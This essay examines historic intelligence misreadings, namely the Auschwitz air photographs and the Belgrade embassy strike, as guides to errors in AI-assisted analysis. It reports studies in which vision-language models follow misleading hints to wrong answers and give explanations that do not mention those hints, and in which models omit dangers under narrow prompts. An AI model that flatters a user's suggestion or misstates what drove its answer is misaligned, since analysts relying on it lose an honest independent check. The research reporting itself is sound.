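# Historic misreadings of imagery and intelligence as a guide to errors in AI-assisted analysis

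## How an image or a report becomes an intelligence judgement

Intelligence analysis turns collected material, such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages and informants' reports, into judgements that a government or a military commander can act on. Analysts rarely see the thing they are judging. They may have only a picture of a building's roof, or the account of someone who claims to have been inside, and must infer the rest. Software trained on data now does part of this work by finding objects in images, describing scenes and searching documents. Analysis is called model-assisted when such software detects, summarises, ranks or judges and a person uses the result.

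Much of what outsiders know about errors in intelligence work comes from failures that later became public. They include Allied interpreters' failure in 1944 to recognise what air photographs of Auschwitz showed, the American strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the assessments of Iraq's weapons in 2002–2003 and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. The errors arose at different stages, which are easier to identify when the whole process is set out.

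### From a question to an action

Military doctrine divides intelligence work into broad phases. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 2-0, Intelligence* has five: planning what to find out, gathering material and making it usable, analysing it and writing up the findings, passing them to the people who need them, and evaluating the work throughout. Tracing an error requires finer steps, which an invented example can illustrate. A long, flat-roofed hall stands on the edge of a town, with a walled yard and one gate. The army built it as a workshop for repairing trucks. Four years ago the army moved out and the town turned the hall into a clinic. Analysts in a hostile country know about the workshop but not the clinic.

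An intelligence judgement starts when somebody asks a question. British doctrine calls this step direction, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* describes it as identifying what information is needed, ranking those needs and assigning the means of collection to them. If the question is "Is the truck workshop still operating?", an analyst who sees vehicles in the yard will probably answer yes. If it is "What happens in this building now?", the same analyst would look for a queue at the gate or an ambulance. This is an example of framing, in which the wording or scope of a task determines what people look for and what they ignore.

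The next step is collection. A satellite photographs the town, an intercept station records telephone calls, and an informant walks past the gate. Each gives a partial view; for example, a satellite that always passes at noon will never photograph the morning queue.

Then a person or program detects an object in the picture, which means only noticing that something is there. Identifying the object means deciding what kind of thing it is. Imagery analysts have a formal scale that separates the two, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale. According to *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997), the scale was needed because simple physical measures such as resolution did not adequately predict what an analyst could get out of an image. It therefore grades images from 0 to 9 by the tasks an analyst can perform with them. In the *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*,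 an analyst can use an ordinary visible-light image at level 2 to "detect large buildings (e.g., hospitals, factories)". That level does not distinguish a hospital from a factory, and the guide does not mention hospitals at any higher level. At level 6 an analyst can identify the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck, and at level 9 the truck's registration number.

Analysts fill that gap by inferring function. Some functions have a visible signature. The guide lists one type of Soviet anti-aircraft missile site as identifiable at level 2 from its road pattern and layout. A clinic in a former workshop has no such signature. It still has the workshop's wide doors and yard, so a sharper image would still show what looks like a workshop. An analyst who writes "vehicle repair" has gone beyond the image and is relying on what such buildings usually are, or on what this one used to be.

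The conclusion next goes into a target database, the military's authoritative store of facilities with their coordinates and functions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) lists the American steps for a basic entry in order: identify the target, locate it, describe it, characterise its function, and put it in the database. A category code stands for the facility's main purpose, so a page of hedged reasoning about doors and vehicles becomes a single code. Each remark in the entry also has a "date of last information", which the standards define as the date someone created or revised the remark. An analyst can reword a remark without a new photograph, so this date may be later than the date anyone last looked at the building.

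Once the clinic moves in, the entry is stale data, meaning a record that was once true but that nobody has updated. Under the 2016 standards, anyone who spots a discrepancy while preparing a target folder files a change request with the office responsible for the record. Only accounts with the right permissions can change the controlled data.

Months later, another analyst combines the entry with other reports. An intercepted caller mentions "the workshop", as people in the town still call the building. The informant has seen trucks at the gate, which were delivering medicines. Finally, someone puts the building on a target list or leaves it alone. A no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack, such as embassies, schools and hospitals, protects the clinic only if someone has added it.

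### How far one piece of evidence should move a judgement

At every step after the first, the analyst already holds an opinion. A prior is what an analyst or model already believes, and how strongly, before seeing a piece of evidence. Having one is unavoidable and mostly useful, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise it. In its simplest form the rule works with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

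posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose the analyst, relying on the database, gives an 80% chance that the hall is still an army workshop, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. A new photograph shows no army trucks in the yard. The analyst estimates that the yard would have no army trucks on 20% of days if the hall were still a workshop, and on 80% of days if it had some other use. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The posterior odds are therefore 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 1 to 1, and the chance that the hall is still a workshop falls from 80% to 50%.

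A colleague who started at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, ends at 4.75 to 1, which is still about 83%. Both have handled the photograph correctly and they still disagree, so a strong prior is not in itself a mistake. It would be a mistake to see the empty yard and decide that the trucks must be indoors, because that raises the 20% after the fact until the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the photograph barely changes the odds. An analyst who does this with every photograph can never learn from them that the army has gone.

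A second photograph multiplies the odds by 0.25 again only if it is independent of the first. Two pictures taken on the same public holiday provide little more evidence than one. A second report copied from the database entry has a likelihood ratio of 1, however official it looks, because it would read the same whether or not the army had left. Treating it as confirmation is circular validation, which means checking a claim against a source derived from that claim.

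### Software along the chain

Object detectors are the oldest of the three types of software now used here. People draw and label boxes around thousands of trucks, aircraft or buildings in training images, and the program learns to draw similar boxes on new images, each with a label and a score. It can only use labels from a fixed list, so if the list contains "truck" and "building" but not "clinic", it can never output "clinic". The operator sets a threshold score, and the program discards any box that scores below it. With a low threshold, the program finds more real trucks but also mistakes more shadows for trucks.

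A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. One part converts the image into numerical codes that the language part can process alongside words, and the language part generates an answer piece by piece. Its answers are not limited to a fixed list, so a user can ask what the hall is for. But the answer depends on the training data and the wording of the question as well as the picture, so priors and framing can both influence it. The model writes a guess about the hall's function in the same fluent prose as a description of its roof.

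The third type, a language model that searches documents, usually works in two stages. A search program picks out the passages that best match the question, and the model writes an answer from them. If the database entry on the workshop matches best, the model may accurately summarise an outdated record. Anything the search misses plays no part in the answer.

The best-known military system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, an AI-supported platform built by Palantir that the US military uses to fuse intelligence and plan strikes. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 with object detection in drone video. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.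 Image recognition is also spreading at sea. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to ‘fingerprint’ dark fleets in the Pacific*, describes a Navy contract with the company Vantor for AI that would "fingerprint" ships trying to avoid notice.

A count of Maven's users does not show how many look at the boxes a detector draws and how many question a language model. There is also little public information about military use of the two newer types. Outside government, both are everyday products in 2026. The general assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept photographs and documents, so a newsroom or a human-rights group can use them on imagery it has bought.

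### How to read a post-mortem

A post-mortem is an official or scholarly inquiry into how a judgement went wrong. Post-mortems supply much of the public evidence about analytic error, but they are a skewed sample because correct judgements do not prompt them.

Most intelligence organisations do not track their own forecasting accuracy, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, so the number of correct calls is usually unknown. A Canadian unit is an exception. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) took 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from about six years of its reports and had subject experts check what had happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to something that happened or below 50% to something that did not. The paper's figures imply that always predicting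 the more common outcome would have been right about 60% of the time. When the analysts' probabilities were off, they were mostly too cautious.

Mandel and Barnes left about a fifth of the numerical forecasts out of their main result because the outcomes were too ambiguous to score, but the accuracy score stayed good when they included those forecasts with middling values. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried about "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier research, in which political experts had done far worse. Predicting whether a country will start a war is also different from interpreting a roof in an image, so the 94% should not be applied to imagery. Still, the forecasting result makes it hard to argue from famous failures that analysts are usually wrong.

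The selection also distorts conclusions about causes. An inquiry into ten mistaken strikes might find that planners relied on an old record in nine of them. But if planners also relied on old records in nine out of ten correct strikes, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the age of the record is no guide to which strikes go wrong. A post-mortem can establish how an error happened, but investigators also need to examine successes to learn how often the same practice does harm.

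The other distortion is hindsight, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured in an experiment first published in 1975 and reprinted in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He later recalled in *Judgment and Decision Making* that the work was strongly influenced by Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, where noise obscured the warning signals. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group of 20 did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups of 20 each read an extra sentence giving a different outcome, so three of the four received a false one. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, given the passage.

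Students who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. A false report had a similar effect, raising the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Across several tests covering four events, all 24 outcomes were judged more likely when they were reported to have happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff calculated that learning the outcome shifted the odds as much as a piece of evidence with a mean likelihood ratio of 1.96.

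The students also judged the evidence differently. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who knew of no result rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while students who believed that the British had won rated it at 5.78. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the outcome barely helped, and the average gain in a second experiment was still 9.2 points.

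Later attempts to repeat that second experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect (0.60 standard deviations). In one of the failures, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; when they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12. The other failure has a summary in almost the same words and may rest on the same data. The bias is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the original figures suggest.

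In a chapter for the CIA, Richards Heuer (1999) applied the finding to people who conduct inquiries. He argued that they tend to see a failure as more predictable than it was, and to judge the analysts more harshly than the evidence warrants. He acknowledged that the subjects were students and that a small trial with working analysts had given no clear-cut result. As a remedy, he suggested asking whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the same information. For example, an inquiry into a strike on the clinic might have a photograph of people queueing at the gate. If the hall had still been a workshop, the same people could have been mistaken for drivers collecting their trucks.

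The kind of error an inquiry finds also matters. In a miss, the sign was in the material but nobody noticed it, as when an analyst counts vehicles and overlooks the ambulance. In a false identification, the analyst records something incorrect, such as "vehicle repair, active". One photograph of the hall can produce both errors. Better images, more time or a wider question may prevent a miss, but a false identification requires someone to challenge the inference.

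Neither remedy helps when the reading was correct but never reached the decision-maker. Suppose a second analyst does see the ambulance, works out that the hall is a clinic and files a change request, but the request is still waiting when the strike goes ahead. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, examines three tests that intelligence services apply to their own work: whether it met professional standards, was accurate, and made a difference to a decision-maker. The second analyst's work passes the first two tests but fails the third. An inquiry that looks only at the final target folder will record this as an analyst's mistake and may recommend better training in reading images, when the fault lay in the handling of change requests.

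## Deciding what to look for: the Auschwitz photographs of 1944 and narrow tasks given to models

Between April 1944 and January 1945, Allied aircraft repeatedly photographed Auschwitz, the group of camps in occupied Poland where Nazi Germany murdered about 1.1 million people, most of them Jews. The crews had orders to photograph a nearby factory. As far as anyone knows, no interpreter who studied the film during the war recognised the gas chambers on it.

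Auschwitz I was the original camp. Auschwitz II, at Birkenau, contained the largest gas chambers and crematoria. Auschwitz III, at Monowitz, held forced labourers for a plant that the chemical company I.G. Farben was building to make synthetic oil and rubber. Downing explains in *Auschwitz* that destroying the synthetic-oil industry was becoming a priority for the Allies because Germany was losing the oilfields of south-eastern Europe.

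### What the aircraft photographed

On 4 April 1944, Charles Barry and Ian McIntyre of 60 Squadron, South African Air Force, flew an unarmed Mosquito from San Severo in Italy and spent four minutes at 26,000 feet over the plant they had been sent to photograph. *The First Allied Aerial Reconnaissance over Auschwitz during World War II* (Foregger, 1989) published Barry's account of the flight. One of the two cameras failed, so the crew made a second run to be sure of covering the plant, and McIntyre left the cameras running longer than usual. Barry believed that this was how part of the camp came to be on the film. He wrote that the crew had "no inkling of the camp being there", and he learned what they had photographed only in 1979.

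The scale of a vertical photograph is the focal length of the lens divided by the height of the aircraft. A 20-inch lens at 26,000 feet gives about 1:15,600, close to the 1:15,569 given in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *An aerial reconnaissance photograph of the Auschwitz area*. At that scale, one millimetre of film covers almost 16 metres of ground. A hut 40 metres long is 2.6 millimetres long on the film, and a person half a metre across is 0.03 millimetres wide, or about a third of a millimetre under a tenfold magnifier. An interpreter could hope to make out buildings, fences, railway lines and crowds, but not what any one person was doing.

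The World War II Multimedia Database's *Aerial Photograph of Monowitz/Buna, Auschwitz III*, which does not list its sources, reports that South African aircraft returned on 31 May, 26 June, 25 August and 8 September, and American aircraft on 8 July and three times between late November and 14 January 1945. The 31 May flight produced three photographs of Birkenau, again from 26,000 feet. PBS's *Auschwitz II (Birkenau)* reproduces one of them, with arrows pointing to prisoners in formation.

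All this effort supported the bombing of the factory. Planners used the film to prepare the raids of 20 August and 13 September, and later flights checked the damage. Film from January 1945 shows more than 940 bomb craters and 44 damaged buildings at the plant. During the September raid, a bomber's camera at 23,000 feet, with a shorter lens, photographed bombs falling over two of Birkenau's crematoria. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum gives the scale of that picture as 1:23,000, so it has less detail than the April photograph although the aircraft was lower.

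Prints went to the Allies' Central Interpretation Unit at Medmenham, near London. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, interpreters labelled Monowitz a concentration camp but never realised the significance of Birkenau. The BBC is more cautious in its caption to a photograph of 23 August, *Auschwitz*. It says that the crew photographed the camp on the way to the plant, and that what the interpreters made of it "is not on record".

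This was a miss rather than a false identification, because the evidence was on the film and nobody reported it. Interpreters do not seem to have mislabelled the crematoria as, say, a boiler house. If one of them did note Birkenau as a labour camp, the note was correct but incomplete, because the SS also held forced labourers there. A reviewer who checked every label on the finished reports would have found no wrong ones.

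### What two analysts found in 1978

After the war the film went into the archives of the Defense Intelligence Agency in Washington. Two CIA photo analysts, Dino Brugioni and Robert Poirier, rediscovered it there in 1978. Brugioni had flown 66 bombing missions during the war and joined the CIA's new photographic intelligence division in 1955, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Dino A. Brugioni collection*. He and Poirier had better equipment than the wartime interpreters, and they knew from survivors' testimony what the buildings were before they looked.

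Their paper, the CIA's *The Holocaust Revisited* (1979), identified the gas chambers and crematoria and followed changes at the camp from one flight to the next. Awesome Stories' *EVIDENCE OF EXTERMINATION?* summarises the main findings. By 26 June the railway spur into Birkenau was complete. The film of 25 August showed a line of about 1,500 people and an open gate to a gas chamber. One picture showed the vents in a gas chamber's roof. By December the Germans were dismantling the installations.

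Each finding combines something visible with something the analysts already knew. They could see the line of people and the open gate, but they inferred that the people were probably walking to their deaths because they knew what stood behind the gate. Without that knowledge, an interpreter might have taken the line for a work detail or for new arrivals waiting to shower, as the SS told many of the victims they would.

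The buildings' appearance did not reveal their purpose. In a passage reproduced in Luminous-Lint's *Gas Chamber and Crematorium*, Brugioni and Poirier noted that witnesses had described the crematoria as "industrial looking" or "bakery-like" and had mentioned the well-kept grounds. The photographs show landscaping around all four installations by 13 September. Survivors also remembered smoke and flame pouring continually from the chimneys, but the two analysts found no positive proof of this on the film they examined. The 23 August photograph, which came to light later in an archive at Keele University, does show a fire, but according to the BBC's caption it comes from a pit where the SS was burning bodies.

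### Would informed interpreters have found the gas chambers?

Nahshon's *Why Auschwitz Was Not destroyed from the Air* summarises an article Brugioni wrote in the early 1980s on why his wartime predecessors had failed. Interpreters worked from a list of priorities and needed advance information about a target. They were looking for rocket sites, defence lines, roads and railways, and were preparing for the Normandy landings. They also looked for prison camps, but detailed study of concentration camps was "not a specific task". Brugioni found that the term "extermination camp" never appeared in their reporting.

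The interpreters did not receive the eyewitness reports that might have changed this. In Brugioni's professional opinion, if they had seen the reports, they "would have no doubt quickly located the gas chambers and crematoriums".

A few years earlier Brugioni had sounded much less confident. According to the 1979 paper, as quoted by Foregger, a wartime interpreter "probably could identify nothing more than the Farben plant" and some labour or prisoner-of-war camps. Colonel Roy Stanley, a photo analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed in a 1981 book that the equipment and techniques of 1944 were not good enough to identify the extermination installations.

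The two opinions are compatible if the earlier one concerns interpreters who had only the photographs. Bayes' rule shows how the same photograph could easily convince one interpreter and leave another indifferent. To use invented numbers, suppose that an interpreter who has never heard of gas chambers gives odds of 1 to 999 that a fenced building with a chimney is a place of mass murder. Suppose also that a long line of people at an open gate is 20 times more probable if it is than if it is not. Seeing the line raises the odds to 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%. A colleague who has read an eyewitness report and starts at even odds ends at 20 to 1, or about 95%.

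Finding the buildings would also have been easier than recognising them. In April 1944 two prisoners, Rudolf Vrba and Alfréd Wetzler, escaped from Auschwitz and dictated a report with rough plans of the camp and its crematoria. An interpreter with that report could have compared the plans with the film and looked for large buildings in the right places near the railway, which is a reasonable task at a scale of 1:15,569.

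Confirming what happened inside the buildings would have been harder. An interpreter who expected constant smoke might have counted its absence as evidence against the witnesses. Brugioni and Poirier's success in 1978 does not show that better information alone would have been enough, because they also had better equipment than the wartime interpreters. Testing that would have required giving wartime equipment and the escapees' report to interpreters who did not know the history, and by 1978 there were none. Hindsight may also have made the buildings look more obvious than they were.

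Interpreters would also have needed time to look, and for that someone with authority would have had to put Birkenau on the priority list, above or beside the rocket sites. By 1945 the unit's store held five million prints, from which interpreters had produced 40,000 reports. Brugioni was probably right that interpreters with the report and an order to search would have located the buildings, but the evidence does not support his "no doubt" or "quickly". There is even less evidence that they could have worked out from aerial photographs what the buildings were for.

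Historians have argued since the late 1970s over whether the Allies could and should have bombed Auschwitz or its railways. The answer also depends on what the Allied governments knew from other sources and what their bombers could hit.

### Radiologists who missed a gorilla

We cannot tell from the historical record whether anyone at Medmenham looked closely at Birkenau and failed to take it in, or never examined that part of the print. Laboratory experiments can distinguish between the two. In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published a test of radiologists, who, like photo interpreters, search large grey images for small signs. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives the details.

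The researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to find lung nodules in five CT scans. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of about ten nodules. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people busy with one task fail to notice something plainly visible that the task does not require.

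Twenty out of 24 is 83%, but with so few participants the true rate could plausibly lie between about 64% and 93%. A gorilla is also an odd test of competence because it isn't a medical finding. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists learn to search for medically important findings outside the question they were asked, and that their profession expects them to report these. They may therefore be better at noticing an unexpected tumour than a gorilla.

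That training does not always protect them. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of the effect in radiology, some of which used realistic findings such as a large breast mass. An example from ophthalmology is closer to what happened at Medmenham. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites a test in which researchers asked 12 ophthalmologists to rule out melanoma, and 11 missed signs of iron toxicity. The doctors were looking at a real disease in their own specialty, but the researchers had asked them about a different one.

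### When the list of labels is too short

An object detector's fixed list of labels creates the same difficulty in a stricter form. An interpreter in 1944 could have added a remark in plain words. A model's response to something outside its list depends on how its makers designed the last step.

Some programs must choose one label for every image or building. A common method, called softmax, converts the program's raw scores into percentages that add up to 100:

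share of a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels on the list

Suppose a program has only three labels for the hall that changed from a truck workshop to a clinic, and scores it 2.0 for "workshop", 1.0 for "warehouse" and 0.1 for "barracks". The formula gives 66%, 24% and 10%. If the developers add a fourth label, "clinic", and the hall scores 2.5 on it, "clinic" gets 52% and "workshop" drops to 32%, though the hall and the photograph are the same. The original 66% was the workshop's share among three options, so a user who read it as the probability that the hall was a workshop would have been badly misled.

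Raising the threshold doesn't help much, since 66% passes many reasonable thresholds. An "other" label helps only if the training images included enough buildings like this one.

A detector that scores objects separately and discards low scores tends to miss things, whereas a model forced to choose a label tends to misidentify them. If the detector has labels only for vehicles, it draws a box around each truck and none around the queue of people at the gate. Someone using the finished map can challenge a wrong box but has nothing to challenge when a box is missing, as with the Auschwitz reports.

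There are good reasons to accept such limits. Shin argues that no deployed system can examine every input for everything that might matter without heavy cost, and that a narrow scope helps make AI affordable and possible to certify. A hospital sends a chest scan to a nodule detector because somebody has tested the detector on nodules, and the same applies to a program that counts aircraft on runways. People who use such tools need to know that the tools have not searched for anything else.

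### Findings that a narrow prompt leaves out

In June 2026 Shin tested whether language models and vision-language models, which have no such list, mention dangers that nobody asked about. The method was to give a model the same case under different instructions. If the model reports a dangerous finding when asked an open question and leaves it out when asked a narrow one, the omission cannot be due to a lack of ability. Shin calls the difference the inattentional gap and calculates it only over cases in which the model reported the finding under the open instruction:

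gap = report rate under the open instruction − report rate under the narrow instruction

The main experiment used 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and, separately, a life-threatening problem such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. Four models received three instructions: to report all clinically significant findings, to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, or to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. When asked for all significant findings, they reported the life-threatening problem almost every time. Predictably, they never mentioned it when told to report only the nodule. The result for the work-up request is more useful, because that request did not forbid them from mentioning other findings.

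In another experiment on images, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto 12 chest pictures, in different positions, to make 48 test images. Shin asked the models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. When asked to describe everything, they reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases.

| Model | Reported the dangerous finding when asked for a nodule work-up | Reported the star when counting ribs |
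|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

Most of the answers would have looked satisfactory to someone who read nothing else. When Shin had the responses to the work-up request judged again, the models had completed the requested task in 91% of cases overall. In this second round, the two OpenAI models' omission rates were about 80%, compared with 91% to 92% in the table, so the exact size of the effect depends on the judging. Both judges were language models that were also being tested. Shin re-scored Haiku's answers using only the other judge and found the headline rates unchanged.

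Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. On 24 of the written cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding at most 9% of the time under either narrow instruction. GPT-5 never reported it, but it returned usable pairs of answers for only 9 cases with the work-up request and 21 with the stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when told that reporting any other finding was forbidden and would be scored as a failure. Shin suggests that developers may have given different weight to following instructions and to reporting dangers, but only the developers could check this.

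Answer length also made a difference. When Shin added a single question about the nodule to a neutral request for a report, the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189, and the models almost stopped reporting the dangerous finding. With three questions, the answers averaged 1,046 characters and Haiku's reporting rate recovered from zero to 88%, but the OpenAI models stayed at zero. A form that asks for a one-word answer is therefore risky even if the question is good.

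A sceptic could say that a model which reports only on the nodule is simply following instructions. Shin replies that the same was true of the people in the gorilla experiments, whose instructions directed their attention elsewhere. However, a radiologist who misses the gorilla cannot report it, whereas in the written cases the dangerous finding is in the text and the model will report it if someone asks a broader question. The result is the same for the person relying on the report, but asking a model a second question takes very little effort.

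Shin tried this with another 24-case test. GPT-4o mini wrote narrow reports that all left out the danger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original case and an open instruction to flag critical omissions. It caught the missing danger in all 24 cases. On 24 similar cases without a hidden danger, it raised three false alerts, none of which involved an invented acute finding. Catching all 24 is encouraging, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as about 12%.

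None of this involved satellite imagery, and the image experiment was rough. Two of the 12 pictures were not X-rays and some were duplicates, though removing them did not change the direction of the results. The open instruction also asked for anything "unexpected or artificial", which was a strong hint about the hidden object, a yellow star. A model asked only to "describe this image" may report less.

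### False premises and suggested answers

Leading questions introduce assumptions, which is a different problem from the omissions caused by narrow ones. For example, "What is the army repairing in this hall?" assumes that the army is there and that it is repairing something. A model can go wrong by accepting such assumptions. It can also err through sycophancy, researchers' term for agreeing with an answer that the user appears to favour. Anchoring, in which an earlier figure or judgement pulls a later one towards it, is closely related.

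Vision-language models often give written words more weight than the picture. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten models followed the text when it disagreed with the image, and misleading text sharply lowered their accuracy. In other work that the review covers, models gave the same answers even after researchers had blurred the image completely, because the wording of the question was enough to produce an answer.

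Even a question that looks neutral can have this effect. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) showed nine models pictures of objects that lacked an essential part and asked whether that part was visible. The models had to choose between "clearly visible", "visible but hard to see" and "not visible", and they often chose an answer that meant yes. The answer format may have contributed, since two of the three options mean yes and none means "I cannot tell". The models' memorised expectation that such objects are complete may also have contributed. The researchers also tried giving the models a written report from an object detector, which said the part had not been found and gave a confidence of 0.03. Here the text was right and the models' reading of the picture was wrong, so always trusting the image over the text would not be safe either.

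*Beyond What They Say* (2026) measured how often models follow a hint to a wrong answer. The researchers took scenes from a polygon task that a model had answered correctly without a hint. They added a mark to the image indicating a particular wrong answer, either alone or with a misleading text. The table gives the number of scenes in which each model switched to that wrong answer.

| Model | Scenes | Switched after the mark alone | Switched after the mark and the text |
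|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 50 | 44 (88%) | 49 (98%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 48 | 8 (17%) | 24 (50%) |
| InternVL | 33 | 31 (94%) | 33 (100%) |

Qwen3.5 was much less susceptible than its predecessor, so the weakness varies between models. It still changed a correct answer in half the scenes when the mark and the text agreed.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to what had influenced them. Qwen2.5 switched in 44 scenes when given only the mark, and in 40 of these its explanation did not mention the hint. When given both hints, it made 49 errors, and its explanations mentioned only the text in 35 of them, only the mark in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. The researchers could not tell whether the model had failed to perceive the mark or had perceived it and not reported it.

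This matters for imagery because analysts routinely annotate their images. The CIA added identifying labels to its enlargements of the Auschwitz photographs in 1978, and those versions are now easy to find. A model that recognises a gas chamber on a labelled print may only have read the label. A box that a colleague has drawn around a supposed launcher could influence a model in the same way.

A model can reasonably give weight to a well-informed suggestion, since users are often right, but this becomes a problem when an analyst treats the model's agreement as a second opinion. If a model always agrees with a correct suggestion and agrees with a wrong one 98% of the time, as Qwen2.5 did in these scenes, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. An analyst who was 80% sure beforehand should still be about 80% sure. At Qwen3.5's rate of 50%, the ratio is 2, which would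 raise 80% to 89%. These figures come from a small, selected set of scenes and do not carry over to other tasks, but an analyst can do the same calculation for any model after testing it with deliberately wrong suggestions.

### One satellite image, three requests

Suppose an analyst has a new satellite image of the hall that used to be a truck workshop. It shows two trucks in the yard, an ambulance parked by the wall and about thirty people waiting at the gate. The analyst can ask a vision-language model about the image in very different ways.

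A narrow request would be "How many trucks are in the yard? Answer with a number." The model may correctly answer "2". That answer is easy to check and to compare with last month's, so the request is sensible for someone tracking truck numbers. But it leaves the model no room to mention the ambulance or the queue, and if the number goes into a file on the workshop, the next reader will probably take it as a sign that the workshop is busy.

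An analyst might make a leading request such as "This is an army vehicle workshop. Confirm that it is still operating." This tells the model what the site is for, which the image cannot establish, and what answer the analyst would like. A compliant model could cite the trucks as proof and describe the people at the gate as drivers or mechanics. Its reply would then repeat the analyst's belief with some visual detail added, and a colleague who saw only the reply might count it as independent support.

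An open request would be: "Describe the buildings, vehicles and people in this image. Then list the plausible uses of the main building, with the evidence in the image for and against each." This gives the ambulance and the queue the best chance of appearing in the answer, but the answer takes longer to read and is more likely to include false alarms. When Shin gave models chest pictures with nothing added and asked for a full description, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of them, while the Claude models did so in 0% to 18%. The model may also suggest a school or a market only because people queue there, so the analyst has to check each suggestion against the picture.

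The order of the requests also matters. If the analyst makes the leading request first and continues in the same conversation, the model generates its next answer from text that already contains the word "workshop". The analyst can avoid this by making the open request first, in a new conversation with an unmarked copy of the image, and asking for the truck count afterwards.

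## Locating a target from stored records: the Belgrade embassy strike of 1999

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured 27 other people, according to *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000). NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to stop its government's repression in Kosovo. The crew believed they were hitting the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought arms for the Yugoslav military. Unlike the interpreters of 1944, who overlooked buildings that nobody had asked them about, the planners of 1999 misidentified a building they had considered for three weeks.

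CIA director George Tenet and deputy defense secretary John Hamre explained the strike to a congressional committee on 22 July 1999. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999) named three failures: a bad method of locating the target, databases with the wrong address for the embassy, and a review that caught neither mistake.

### From a street address to a building

In March 1999 the military was short of targets, and CIA officers proposed the arms agency. The CIA usually advised on which kinds of target mattered most, and according to Tenet it had never before proposed a target and assembled the whole package by itself. FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, the media-watch group's summary of the newspaper's inquiry, traces the proposal to a small CIA office that dealt with the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological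 weapons and had no targeting experience.

The officers had the right address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April they looked for the building on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of the three showed the agency's headquarters or the embassy's new site. The 1997 map had an unidentified building on that site and placed the embassy in Old Belgrade, which it had left in 1996.

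One officer then turned to "intersection" and "resection", two methods the US military teaches for land navigation. In intersection, a soldier takes compass bearings to a distant object from two known points and draws them as lines on the map. The object lies where the lines cross. In resection, a lost soldier takes bearings to two landmarks and draws lines back from them on the map, which cross at the soldier's own position. Even careful use gives only an approximate answer. At a distance of 1.6 kilometres, a two-degree error in a bearing moves the line by about 56 metres, which in a city can mean a different building.

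Because nobody had found the building, the officer could not take a bearing to it and used street numbers instead. Thomas Pickering, an American under secretary of state, explained the procedure to the Chinese government in June (Pickering, 1999, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*). He said the maps did show the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters, which were all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti and had known addresses. Someone drew parallel lines from those buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the street numbers there would be the same.

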